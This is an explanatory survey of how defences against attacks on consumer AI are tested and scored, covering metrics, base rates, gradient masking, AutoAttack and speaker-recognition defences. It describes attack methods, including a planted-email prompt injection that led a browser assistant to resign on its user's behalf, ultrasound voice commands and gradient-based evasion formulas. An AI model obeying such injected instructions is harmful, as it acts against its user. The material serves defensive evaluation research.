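# Comparing defences against attacks on consumer AI: how simulation studies are designed, scored and misread

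## What a defence comparison measures

Consumer AI systems are products that use a trained model to interpret something for an ordinary user and then answer, sort or act on it. They include chatbots, voice assistants, cameras that recognise faces, mail filters, malware scanners and newer assistants that operate a web browser. All of them take in material from strangers, so an attacker rarely needs to break into one. A suitable sound, picture, message or web page may be enough to make it misbehave. Developers respond with defences, and researchers compare those defences by running simulated attacks against each and scoring the results. The scores, usually percentages, are harder to interpret than they look because they depend on who played the attacker, under what rules, and what counted as a success.

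### How attackers reach the product

A voice assistant processes any sound its microphone picks up, including sound people cannot hear. *SUAD* (2025) describes an attack that sends ultrasound through solid material to a phone, which processes it as a spoken command. The attack activated the assistant on six smartphones with success rates above 89.8%. A defence that emits an inaudible interfering signal blocked more than 98% of such attacks.

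Cameras have a similar weakness. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards institute NIST, lists printed eyeglass frames that make a face recognition system fail to detect the wearer or misidentify them as someone else. It also describes how researchers trained their own model to imitate Proofpoint's email protection system, studied the imitation, and used what they learnt to get past the real one.

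A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content a model reads, which diverts the model from its user's task. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on a browser assistant that used a planted email with instructions to send the user's chief executive a resignation letter. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the assistant came across the email while working on the request, followed the instructions and resigned on the user's behalf. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words a prompt to get something from the model that its developer has forbidden.

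Real attackers often use cruder methods than the mathematically skilled attacker a simulation may assume. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 deliberate evasions. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no optimisation. A simulation built around a mathematically skilled attacker therefore tests something close to the worst case, and may not represent the attacks a product usually faces.

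### The parts of a comparison

A comparative study needs a target, which is the product or model under attack, and two or more defences to apply to it. It also needs a set of simulated attacks, a rule for scoring them, and a baseline to compare each defence against. The simplest baseline is the same model without the defence.

The result of a defence comparison can depend on the target, meaning the exact model under attack. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on large language models from leading security and software engineering conferences of 2023 and 2024. They found at least one methodological pitfall in every paper, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. Two of the more common pitfalls concern the target, and each appeared in more than a fifth of the papers. One is drawing conclusions about a model from tests on a stand-in.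 The other is leaving unclear which version of a model was tested. A name such as ChatGPT covers a series of versions. In their own experiments, Evertz and colleagues found that a model's version, and even the numerical precision of its stored weights, affects how well it withstands jailbreaks. If two defences are tested on different versions of a chatbot, their results may therefore differ only because of the versions.

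Defences apply to different parts of an AI product. Adversarial training changes the model itself by adding attacked examples, with the correct answers, to its training data. A guardrail is a separate filter that can block a model's inputs or outputs. Other defences restrict what the product may do, for example by requiring a browser assistant to get its user's confirmation before it sends an email.

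The simulated attacks are based on a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker can change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence, since without it nobody could say what would refute the developer's claim. It also determines which tests are fair. If a developer claims that a product withstands small changes to an image and a tester defeats it with large ones, the tester has learnt something useful about the product but has not refuted the claim. For images and sound, the threat model usually includes a perturbation budget, the largest change to an input that the simulated attacker may make. Radanliev, Santos and Maple, in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, ran a standard attack on an image classifier at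 three budgets and found, as expected, more errors at the larger ones, so a score means very little unless the budget is reported with it.

An attack is static if the tester fixed it in advance without regard to the defence under test, and adaptive if the tester designed or revised it using knowledge of the defence or its responses. Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility" because existing attacks were developed against existing defences, and a new defence may stop them by accident. For example, it may hide the model's gradients, which an attacker uses to find the small input changes that do the most damage, while the damaging inputs still work. Researchers later retested twelve chatbot defences with adaptive attacks.

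A weak baseline can make a defence look better than it is, just as a weak attack can. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) compared a neural network designed to find vulnerabilities in source code with a simple linear classifier. The linear classifier did better on the same data, so the neural network was not the advance it would have seemed without the comparison.

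A person, a fixed rule or another model must then judge whether each attack succeeded, and any mistakes in that judgement directly affect the score.

### Simulated attackers and absent customers

The OpenAI test used substitutes for most parts of a real attack. The attacker was a language model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded attacks that worked. The model proposed an injection and sent it to a simulator, which simulated how the browser assistant would react. The model then received the full record of the assistant's reasoning and actions, revised the injection and tried again, repeating this several times before settling on a final version. In the demonstration, a seeded inbox served as the environment, and a routine request for an out-of-office reply stood in for the user. Other studies simulate less. The ultrasound experiments ran on real phones and lacked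 only a real criminal.

Simulation lets researchers search for failures instead of waiting for them. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a test of a million random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion trials. An attacker who looks for that failure may find it quickly.

The alternative to simulation is to attack the product while customers are using it, which might send a real resignation letter to a chief executive. USENIX, which runs one of the main academic security conferences, says in its ethics guidelines for 2025 that researchers should analyse the possible harm to the provider and other users before testing a live service without informed consent. They should also consider other methods, even more difficult ones. USENIX counts violating people's right to consent or privacy as a bad outcome even if nobody suffers tangible harm.

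Testing defences only in the laboratory makes the results less realistic. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from top security conferences and found that more than half relied, at least in part, on laboratory tests without discussing their practical limits. They prefer trial deployments but accept that ethical and privacy concerns sometimes rule these out.

### White-box and black-box access

With white-box access, the simulated attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture, parameters and training data. With black-box access, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can only send inputs and see the outputs, as any customer can. Some products return a confidence score with each answer, which lets the attacker see whether the last change helped, while others return only the final decision. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent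 black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a substitute model, develop an attack on it with full knowledge and then use that attack on the target. Many gray-box settings fall between these two extremes, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

White-box tests give the attacker the model's parameters, which few outsiders have for a commercial product. The argument for them comes from cryptography, where designers assume that attackers will learn the method and keep only a small key secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender such a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot work it out from the system's answers. They add that a defence which withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but that the reverse does not follow. That inference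 holds only if the white-box attack was a good one, because a tester who has every parameter but searches poorly can do worse than a patient outsider.

Access also affects comparisons between companies. OpenAI gave its automated attacker the assistant's reasoning traces, which outsiders never see. The attacker's success rate may well be higher than any outsider could achieve against the same product. Comparing that rate with a rival's black-box figure would penalise the company that tested harder.

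### Four rates

Most comparisons are based on four numbers. Here *f* is the system, *x<sub>i</sub>* is a test input, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correct response to it and *n* is the number of inputs. The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unattacked inputs that the system handles correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]$$

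Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the system still handles correctly when an attacker works on each within a stated limit. With *D* for the size of a change and *ε* for the perturbation budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x':\,D(x_i,x')\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i]$$

Taking the minimum means that an input counts as a failure if even one change within the budget is harmful. Researchers can rarely check every change, so they report how the system performed against the attacks they tried. The published figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and weak attacks make the published figure higher.

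Attack success rate suits chatbots and browser assistants, where the attacker pursues a goal and may have several tries:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{attack goals judged achieved within }K\text{ attempts}}{\text{attack goals tried}}$$

The number of attempts, *K*, belongs in any statement of the rate. The false alarm rate covers the harm a defence does to people who are attacking nobody:

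$$\text{false alarm rate}=\frac{\text{harmless inputs or tasks blocked}}{\text{all harmless inputs or tasks}}$$

These definitions can be confusing even for a plain classifier. Suppose a camera recognises 90 of 100 faces, and an attack then makes it fail on 18 of those 90. Robust accuracy is 72%. The attack success rate is 20% (18 of 90) if it counts only faces the camera recognised before the attack, but 28% (28 of 100) if it counts every wrong answer under attack. Papers differ on this convention, as Carlini and colleagues note, so two studies can report different success rates for identical behaviour.

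### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to withstand a specified set of attacks. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a position paper from Princeton University, present it as a game. The defender, who knows what space of attacks to expect, chooses a defence method. The attacker, who may know the method, chooses a procedure for searching that space. The defender then trains and releases the model, and the attacker uses the procedure to attack it. The defender wins if the model's error stays below one threshold under attack and below another on ordinary inputs. The game ends there, so if someone later invents a new type of attack, the defender and attacker have to start again.

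Dai and colleagues think a single model is unlikely to withstand all present and future attacks. They cite an earlier benchmark that tested image classifiers against a wide range of attacks, in which the best method had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% against the attack that hurt it most. Averaging over attacks can hide this kind of weakness. A model with 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy under three attacks averages 60%, but an attacker who can choose the most effective of the three for each input will reduce its accuracy to 10% or less. Dai and colleagues consider worst-case scoring more realistic for security because attackers keep using whatever works.

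Resilience is the ability of a defence to adapt quickly to attacks that nobody foresaw. The 2024 paper defines it by what must hold when a new attack appears:

- On attacks already known, the error stays below a threshold *δ<sub>k</sub>*.
- On the new attack the error may be larger, up to a looser threshold *δ<sub>u</sub>*.
- Within a short period *Δt* the defender produces an updated model whose error is back below *δ<sub>k</sub>*, with the new attack now included.
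- On ordinary inputs the error never exceeds *δ<sub>c</sub>*, before or after the update.

Under these definitions, robustness is resilience at a single moment, but many papers use the words interchangeably. *Adversarial Attack*, an article on threats to smart devices, uses "resilience" for what adversarial training gives a model, which is robustness as defined here.

To measure resilience, researchers need to track a defence over time as new attacks arrive. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested this on image classifiers, in a simplified setting where the defender learns exactly how each new attack works. They trained each model for 100 passes through the data, then adapted it to each new attack with 10 more. Plain retraining on the new attack made the model less resistant to the old ones. Adding a penalty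 on how far an attack could shift the model's output scores preserved more of that resistance and raised worst-case accuracy across three types of attack by 5.48%. Defending a real system is harder because the defender may see only suspicious inputs, without the correct labels, and an attacker who knows that the system learns from its inputs can feed it misleading ones.

OpenAI's handling of the resignation attack shows the same idea in a product. After its automated attacker found a new class of injections, the company trained a new version of the assistant against them and released it to all users. But OpenAI did not report a success rate from before or after the update, or the time from discovery to release. Its account shows that the company has a process for adapting, but not how well or how fast that process works.

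### An invented example: two mail filters

In this invented example, an email provider is choosing between two filters. Filter A lets through 5% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 4%. Filter B lets through 10% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The provider handles 100,000 messages, of which 100 are attacks. A stops 95 attacks and wrongly blocks about 4,000 messages, while B stops 90 attacks and wrongly blocks about 500 messages.

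A is twice as good if judged by attack success rate alone. But it stops only five more attacks while wrongly blocking about 3,500 more messages, or 700 for each extra attack stopped. A is the better filter only if one missed attack does more harm than 700 wrongly blocked messages. That may be true for a company's payments department, but it probably isn't for someone waiting to hear about a job.

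The figure of 700 depends on how common attacks are. Let *p* be the share of attacks in the mail, *L* the cost of a missed attack and *H* the cost of a blocked harmless message. A lets through 5 percentage points fewer of the attacks and blocks 3.5 points more of the harmless mail, so it is the better choice when

$$0.05\,p\,L > 0.035\,(1-p)\,H,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{L}{H} > 0.7\,\frac{1-p}{p}$$

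| Attacks in 100,000 messages | A: attacks missed | A: harmless messages blocked | B: attacks missed | B: harmless messages blocked | A is better if a missed attack costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3,996 | 10 | about 500 | 699 blocked messages |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3,960 | 100 | 495 | 69 blocked messages |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3,600 | 1,000 | 450 | 6.3 blocked messages |
| 50,000 | 2,500 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.7 blocked messages |

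In the last row, half the messages in the test set are attacks. A makes 4,500 mistakes there and B makes 5,250, so a researcher who ranked them by accuracy would pick A. In the first row, which is the provider's actual mail, the same filters make about 4,000 and 510 mistakes respectively. Because attacks are rare in that mail, a filter that blocked nothing would make only 100 mistakes and score 99.9% for accuracy, better than either A or B.

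Arp and colleagues call neglecting this effect the base rate fallacy. In their example, a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. If there is one attack for every 100 harmless inputs, it raises about 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. They recommend reporting precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, along with the share of attacks caught. In the invented example, A's precision is about 2% and B's is about 15%.

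Published results show the same gap between accuracy and precision. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) compares language models as mail filters, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, both since superseded. On English mail, both models caught 88.9% of the phishing messages. GPT-4o was 89.9% accurate with a false alarm rate of 10.0%, but its precision was 32.0%, so about two-thirds of its alarms were false. Claude Sonnet 4 was 97.2% accurate, with a false alarm rate of 2.4% and a precision of 66.7%.

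Those percentages imply that roughly one test message in twenty was phishing, and they could come from a test with as few as nine phishing messages among 179. If there were only nine, catching one more would have raised the detection rate from 88.9% to 100%. If phishing made up one message in a thousand and both models kept the same detection and false-positive rates, precision would fall to about 4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 1% for GPT-4o.

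## Image and voice recognition: when a failed attack does not prove a strong defence

A defence's published robust accuracy is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy, which may be much lower. For more than a decade, researchers in image recognition have repeatedly re-tested defences that had good published scores, using more careful attacks, and the scores have fallen, sometimes to zero. Voice recognition has much the same problem, though researchers have been testing its defences for less time.

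### Following the gradient

An image classifier uses the brightness of an image's pixels to compute a score for each possible label, then outputs the highest-scoring label. A loss function measures how wrong the scores are. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, and how steeply. An attacker with white-box access can use this gradient to adjust the image, much as developers use gradients to adjust the model during training.

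The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does this in one step:

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, *f* the classifier, *L* the loss and *ε* the perturbation budget. The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The budget here caps the change to any single pixel, a measure written as ℓ<sub>∞</sub>. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255, or about 0.03.

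A single step works well only if the gradient at the starting point is a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, write the rule as

$$x_{i+1}=P_{\varepsilon,x}\big(x_i+\alpha_i\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla \mathcal{L}(f(x_i),y))\big)$$

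where *α<sub>i</sub>* is the step size and *P* pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. The search starts from the original image plus random noise within the budget, so separate runs can take different routes.

*Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) ran both attacks on a small, undefended classifier of handwritten digits, using 20 steps of size 0.01 for PGD.

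| Budget *ε* | 0 (no attack) | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 98.63% | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

At a budget of 0.15, a tester who ran only FGSM would have reported nearly twice the robust accuracy measured with PGD. Both rows show results for the same model, and the only difference is how well each attack searches for inputs that fool it.

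### A classifier that hides its gradient

Some models give these attacks nothing to follow. For example, a classifier might receive a single brightness value, round it to the nearest tenth and answer "dark" if the result is below 0.5 and "light" otherwise. An input of 0.42 rounds to 0.4, and the classifier correctly answers "dark". An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.05 can choose any value from 0.37 to 0.47. Values from 0.45 upwards round to 0.5 and get the wrong answer, so the classifier is not robust at this input.

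FGSM fails to find the error because 0.42 still rounds to 0.4 after a tiny change, so the loss does not change and the gradient is zero. The update rule gives 0.42 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.42. PGD stalls in the same way unless its random start lands at 0.45 or above, which it does one time in five. A tester who ran PGD once on many inputs like this one would report a robust accuracy of about 80%, although the true figure is zero.

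Researchers call this gradient masking. To get around it, an attacker can keep the rounding when calculating the classifier's answer but ignore it when calculating the gradient, as though the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but now has the right sign, +1, so FGSM moves the input to 0.47 and the classifier answers "light". An attacker without any gradient could also find the error by trying 0.43, 0.44 and so on. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, point out that attacks that use only a model's final answers have worked against gradient masking, against defences that process the input first, and against adversarial training.

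Hummel and colleagues tested a rounding defence. They took the images that PGD had produced at a budget of 0.15, reduced them to 16 brightness levels and classified them again. Accuracy rose from 32.47% to 46.56%. The gain stayed between 14.08 and 14.60 percentage points over five random starts, so it was not due to luck. But PGD had produced those images against the model without rounding, so the test was static. If the 16 levels are evenly spaced, they lie about 0.067 apart, and the budget is more than twice that gap. An attacker who knew about the rounding could therefore push pixels from one level to another. Hummel and colleagues present the defence only as an illustration and do not claim that it offers strong protection.

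### Two rounds of retesting

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's machine learning conference ICLR (International Conference on Learning Representations). The developers of all nine claimed white-box robustness but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially. Their attacks stayed within the threat model that each defence's developers had stated, so the failures were not due to a larger attack budget.

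The seven defences hid their gradients in three ways. Some used steps such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues developed the remedy described above for these steps and called it Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Others processed the input randomly, so each gradient reflected a different random draw. A third group ran the input through so many repeated calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew too large to use.

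After the retest, four of the seven had 0% accuracy, and two more had 5% and 9%. Some of these figures are for the developers' method alone, without the adversarial training they had combined with it. The seventh, which was only partially defeated, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The better one scored 47% at a budget of 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

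Athalye and colleagues also listed results that should make a tester suspicious:

- A one-step attack does better than a repeated-step attack.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

A search that works properly should not produce any of these. The rounding classifier shows at least two, since random guesses succeed where FGSM fails, and FGSM keeps failing however large its budget. The list takes little effort to check, though Athalye and colleagues warn that it may not catch every case.

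Developers responded by including adaptive attacks in their own tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then attacked thirteen defences from ICLR and two other leading conferences, all of which had been tested this way, and defeated every one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one must be carefully tuned to the defence. The statement "we evaluated against an adaptive attack" is therefore weak evidence unless the paper also describes the attack and how hard the developers tried to make it work.

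One successful attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but failed attacks cannot prove it, because a better attack may exist. Certified defences avoid this problem by proving that no change to the input up to a certain size can alter the model's answer. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the field and finds that the certified sizes are typically too small to cover even changes that people cannot see, and that the proofs require a lot of computation. Adversarial training still withstands adaptive attacks to a useful degree, but it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs and does not carry over to other threat models.

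### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Careful retesting by hand is slow, and two defences retested by different people are hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, offered a standard test called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with settings that are the same for every defence, so a developer cannot get a flattering result by choosing a poor step size. Each attack covers a weakness of the others:

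- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and serves as the general-purpose search.
- **APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a loss based on the ratios between gaps in the label scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change these ratios, so the attack still has a gradient to follow when a model's scores are so extreme that cross-entropy goes flat.
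- **FAB** (Fast Adaptive Boundary) looks for the smallest change that carries an image across the boundary into another label.
- **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradient, so it can succeed where masking stops the other three.

An image counts as correctly handled only if all four attacks fail on it. Suppose two attacks each defeat 40 of 100 images, with 25 images defeated by both. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they defeat 55 images, which lowers it to 45%. Croce and Hein give this as one reason for using varied attacks. The other is that a particular attack can fail badly on some classifiers, while at least one of the four always worked well in their tests.

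According to Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then adopted AutoAttack as its standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the leaderboard covered more than 120 defended models by 2022. For each model, it lists both the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate. The second figure is useful because someone may have found an attack that is stronger than AutoAttack on that particular model.

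AutoAttack only partly answers the objection of Tramèr and colleagues. It calculates its changes on the defended model, so it is harder to withstand than a set of images prepared in advance. But its methods and goal are the same for every defence, and developers know both before they start. Talluri cites work by Guo and colleagues in which a different attack beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A good AutoAttack score is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement for a defence, but it is weaker evidence when the defence differs from the designs AutoAttack's creators had in mind.

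### A dummy class that absorbs the attack

Wang and colleagues proposed such a design in 2024. To avoid the usual trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, they paired every real label with a dummy label, so a classifier with *K* labels has 2*K* scores. Training steers ordinary images towards the real label and attacked images towards its dummy. If a dummy label gets the highest score, the system converts it back to the real one, so an image that an attacker has pushed from "cat" to "dummy cat" is still classified as a cat.

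AutoAttack aims to push the score of the correct label, *z<sub>y</sub>*, below the highest other score:

$$z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i<0$$

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for cat, 1.5 for dummy cat and 1.0 for dog. Lowering the cat score to 1.4 meets this condition, and the defence's training has made that the easiest way to meet it. The system still answers "cat", because the dummy is now on top. To cause a real error, the attacker must get both cat scores below the score of some other label:

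$$\max(z_y,\,z_{y+K})-\max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i<0$$

Yu and colleagues built an attack for this second condition. It lowers the scores of the real label and its twin together, using a weight between 0 and 1 that shifts smoothly to put more emphasis on whichever score is higher. They tested it on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, against three versions of the defence, each combining dummy classes with a different adversarial training method.

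| Training method, with dummy classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Consistency-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

PGD-AT ranked first of the three defences under AutoAttack, and MART ranked last. The new attack reverses the order, so a developer choosing by AutoAttack score would have picked the weakest. More computing time would have done little to correct the ranking, because AutoAttack was optimising for the wrong objective. It used 4,900 steps, while the new attack surpassed its result on the PGD-AT version within three.

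The table does not show whether dummy classes help, because it has no row for the same networks without them. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for ordinary adversarial training on the same dataset at almost exactly the same budget, which is higher than all three figures in the last column. That comparison is only suggestive, because the networks differed and the 2018 attacks were probably weaker.

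### From a single budget to a curve

RobustBench ranks its models at one budget for each way of measuring a change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, show how much can depend on that choice. They propose to find, for each image, the size *d*(*x*) of the smallest change that makes the model fail, and then to plot the share of images that survive at every budget:

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,d(x_i)>\varepsilon\,]$$

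The curve begins at clean accuracy and falls to zero as the budget grows. Each row of the digit results above is a rough, seven-point version of such a curve. A defence with a high curve that drops suddenly may suit a product whose attackers can make only tiny changes, while one with a lower, flatter curve may suit a product whose attackers have more freedom. Testing at a single budget cannot show which kind of curve a defence has.

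Scionis and colleagues tested 30 defended models, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, with 1,000 images for each test. The ranking of two of the CIFAR-10 models depends on the attack budget, which limits how much an image can be changed. Under the ℓ<sub>2</sub> measure, which reflects the overall size of a change across all pixels, they score 71.1% and 58.9% against AutoAttack at the standard budget of 0.5, but the second model scores higher at larger budgets. An index that Scionis and colleagues calculate from the whole curve of scores across budgets puts the second model slightly ahead, at 60.4 to 59.5.

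Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ<sub>2</sub>, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places, and under ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two. Some of this movement may matter little in practice. At a budget near zero, a ranking reflects mostly clean accuracy, and at a very large one, it can depend on the handful of images that models still classify correctly. Under ℓ<sub>∞</sub>, the researchers found only one pair of models that swapped places solely at budgets above the standard one, so most of the reordering under that norm probably happens at smaller budgets.

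How the size of a change is measured affects the ranking even more. The CIFAR-10 model that ranked first under ℓ<sub>∞</sub> was 16th of 20 under ℓ<sub>2</sub> and 14th under ℓ<sub>1</sub>, which adds up the changes to all the pixels. The model that ranked first under ℓ<sub>1</sub> was 16th under ℓ<sub>∞</sub>. Each of these two models did best on the measure its developers had trained it against. A leaderboard position therefore reflects resistance to one type of change, and the threat model has to specify whether an attacker would use that type.

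The curves also allow a tester to reject a weak defence after only a brief test. Every *d*(*x*) comes from a successful change, so further searching can lower the curve but not raise it. If a new defence's curve after a brief test already lies below an established defence's curve after a full test, the tester can reject the new defence without testing it further. A higher curve after a brief test does not show that the new defence is stronger, because further testing may lower it.

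Scionis and colleagues' index has its own drawbacks. It compares the area under a model's curve with that of an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best model in the group, so a model's score depends on which others are included. It also turns the curve back into a single number, and very different curves can enclose the same area. More seriously, all the attacks used to produce the curves follow gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks do not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients, so a masked gradient would produce a high curve just as it produces a high score.

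### Twenty-two ways to process a voice

Speaker recognition identifies a person by voice, for example when a bank confirms a caller's identity. An attacker can add faint noise to a recording so that the system identifies a different speaker. One defence is to process the sound before the system analyses it, to try to destroy the added noise while leaving the voice intact. Earlier studies had tested five such transformations, each against a few attacks that took no account of the defence. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) compared 22 transformations under the same conditions.

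The study's main target was an open-source system that had to decide which of ten enrolled people was speaking. It identified the speaker correctly in 99.8% of 1,000 unattacked recordings. The study used four white-box attacks, including FGSM and PGD, and three black-box attacks. Of the black-box attacks, FAKEBOB estimates the gradient from the system's responses, SirenAttack moves a swarm of candidate sounds towards a solution, and Kenansville removes parts of the signal, using only the system's final decision. Most of the attacks could change each sound sample by at most 0.002.

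In the static tests, several transformations looked useful. PGD reduced the undefended system's accuracy to 0%. Adding random noise to each recording kept accuracy at 75% or higher, and rounding the waveform kept it at 55% or higher. Chen and colleagues then ran every attack with full knowledge of the defence. The white-box attacks used BPDA when the processing had no usable gradient, and averaged over many random draws when it was random.

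| Type of processing | Adaptive white-box attacks | Adaptive black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the waveform | Less effective than in static tests | Less effective |
| Compression at a constant bit rate (five formats) | No less effective, but see below | Less effective |
| Compression at a variable bit rate (AAC and MP3) | Broken with little extra distortion | More effective than in static tests against two of the attacks |
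| Smoothing and filtering (five methods) | Less effective | Less effective, with some exceptions against SirenAttack |
| Random noise, and grouping of sound features | Broken by averaging or by a stronger attack | Still effective, except noise against Kenansville |

The exceptions for SirenAttack occurred because a budget of 0.002 made the attack too weak to get past four of the smoothing and filtering methods. With ten times that budget, the adaptive version beat the static one on all four, lowering accuracy by at least 16%.

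Compression at a constant bit rate appears to withstand the white-box attacks best, but this is the study's clearest example of a failed attack that proves little. BPDA treated the compression step as though it returned its input unchanged. That is nearly true of rounding and variable-rate compression, but constant-rate compression alters the sound much more, so the resulting gradient pointed the wrong way. Chen and colleagues say that a better approximation is needed and suggest aligning the compressed and original sounds in time before comparing them.

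Ordinary PGD, a static attack not adapted to the defence, reduced accuracy to about 14% with the best of the five compression formats and to 0% with MP3. An attacker who knows about the compression can still use this simpler attack, so a fair score for a defence is the lowest accuracy that any attack produced, static or adaptive. By that standard, none of the five formats offered much protection against a white-box attacker.

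Compression did make some attacks louder. One white-box attack has no fixed noise limit and searches for the quietest change that works. With constant-rate AAC compression, the signal-to-noise ratio of its recordings fell from about 53 to 33 decibels, roughly a hundredfold increase in noise power. The attack still succeeded often, so a table of success rates alone would not show this benefit. Chen and colleagues do not know how closely their measures match human hearing, so it is unclear whether a listener would notice the noise.

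### Testing a defence that behaves randomly

Random processing gives the attacker a slightly different system each time. A gradient from one draw may point in a direction that is useless for the next. Expectation over Transformation, the averaging method that Athalye and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used, replaces the loss for a single draw with the mean over *R* draws:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\mathcal{L}(f(g_r(x)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\mathcal{L}\big(f(g_{r_j}(x)),y\big)$$

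Here *g<sub>r</sub>* is the processing step under random draw *r*. The noise averages out only if *R* is large enough. Otherwise the gradient is unreliable, the attack makes little steady progress, and the defence scores well.

Chen and colleagues measured this effect on a defence they had designed. A speaker-recognition system cuts a recording into short frames and describes each frame with a list of numbers. Their defence groups similar frames, starting from randomly chosen ones, and replaces each group with its average. They combined it with adversarial training in a second system that recognised 251 speakers. In the first test, the attack averaged over 50 random draws of the defence. They then raised the number of draws to 275, adjusted the step size, and ran the tuned attack on 1,000 of the 2,887 test recordings.

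| System | Clean accuracy | Under 100-step PGD, first test | Under 100-step PGD, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99.06% | 0% | not tested |
| Adversarial training | 95.67% | 53.83% | 47.0% |
| Adversarial training with random grouping | 97.81% | 85.50% | 60.62% |

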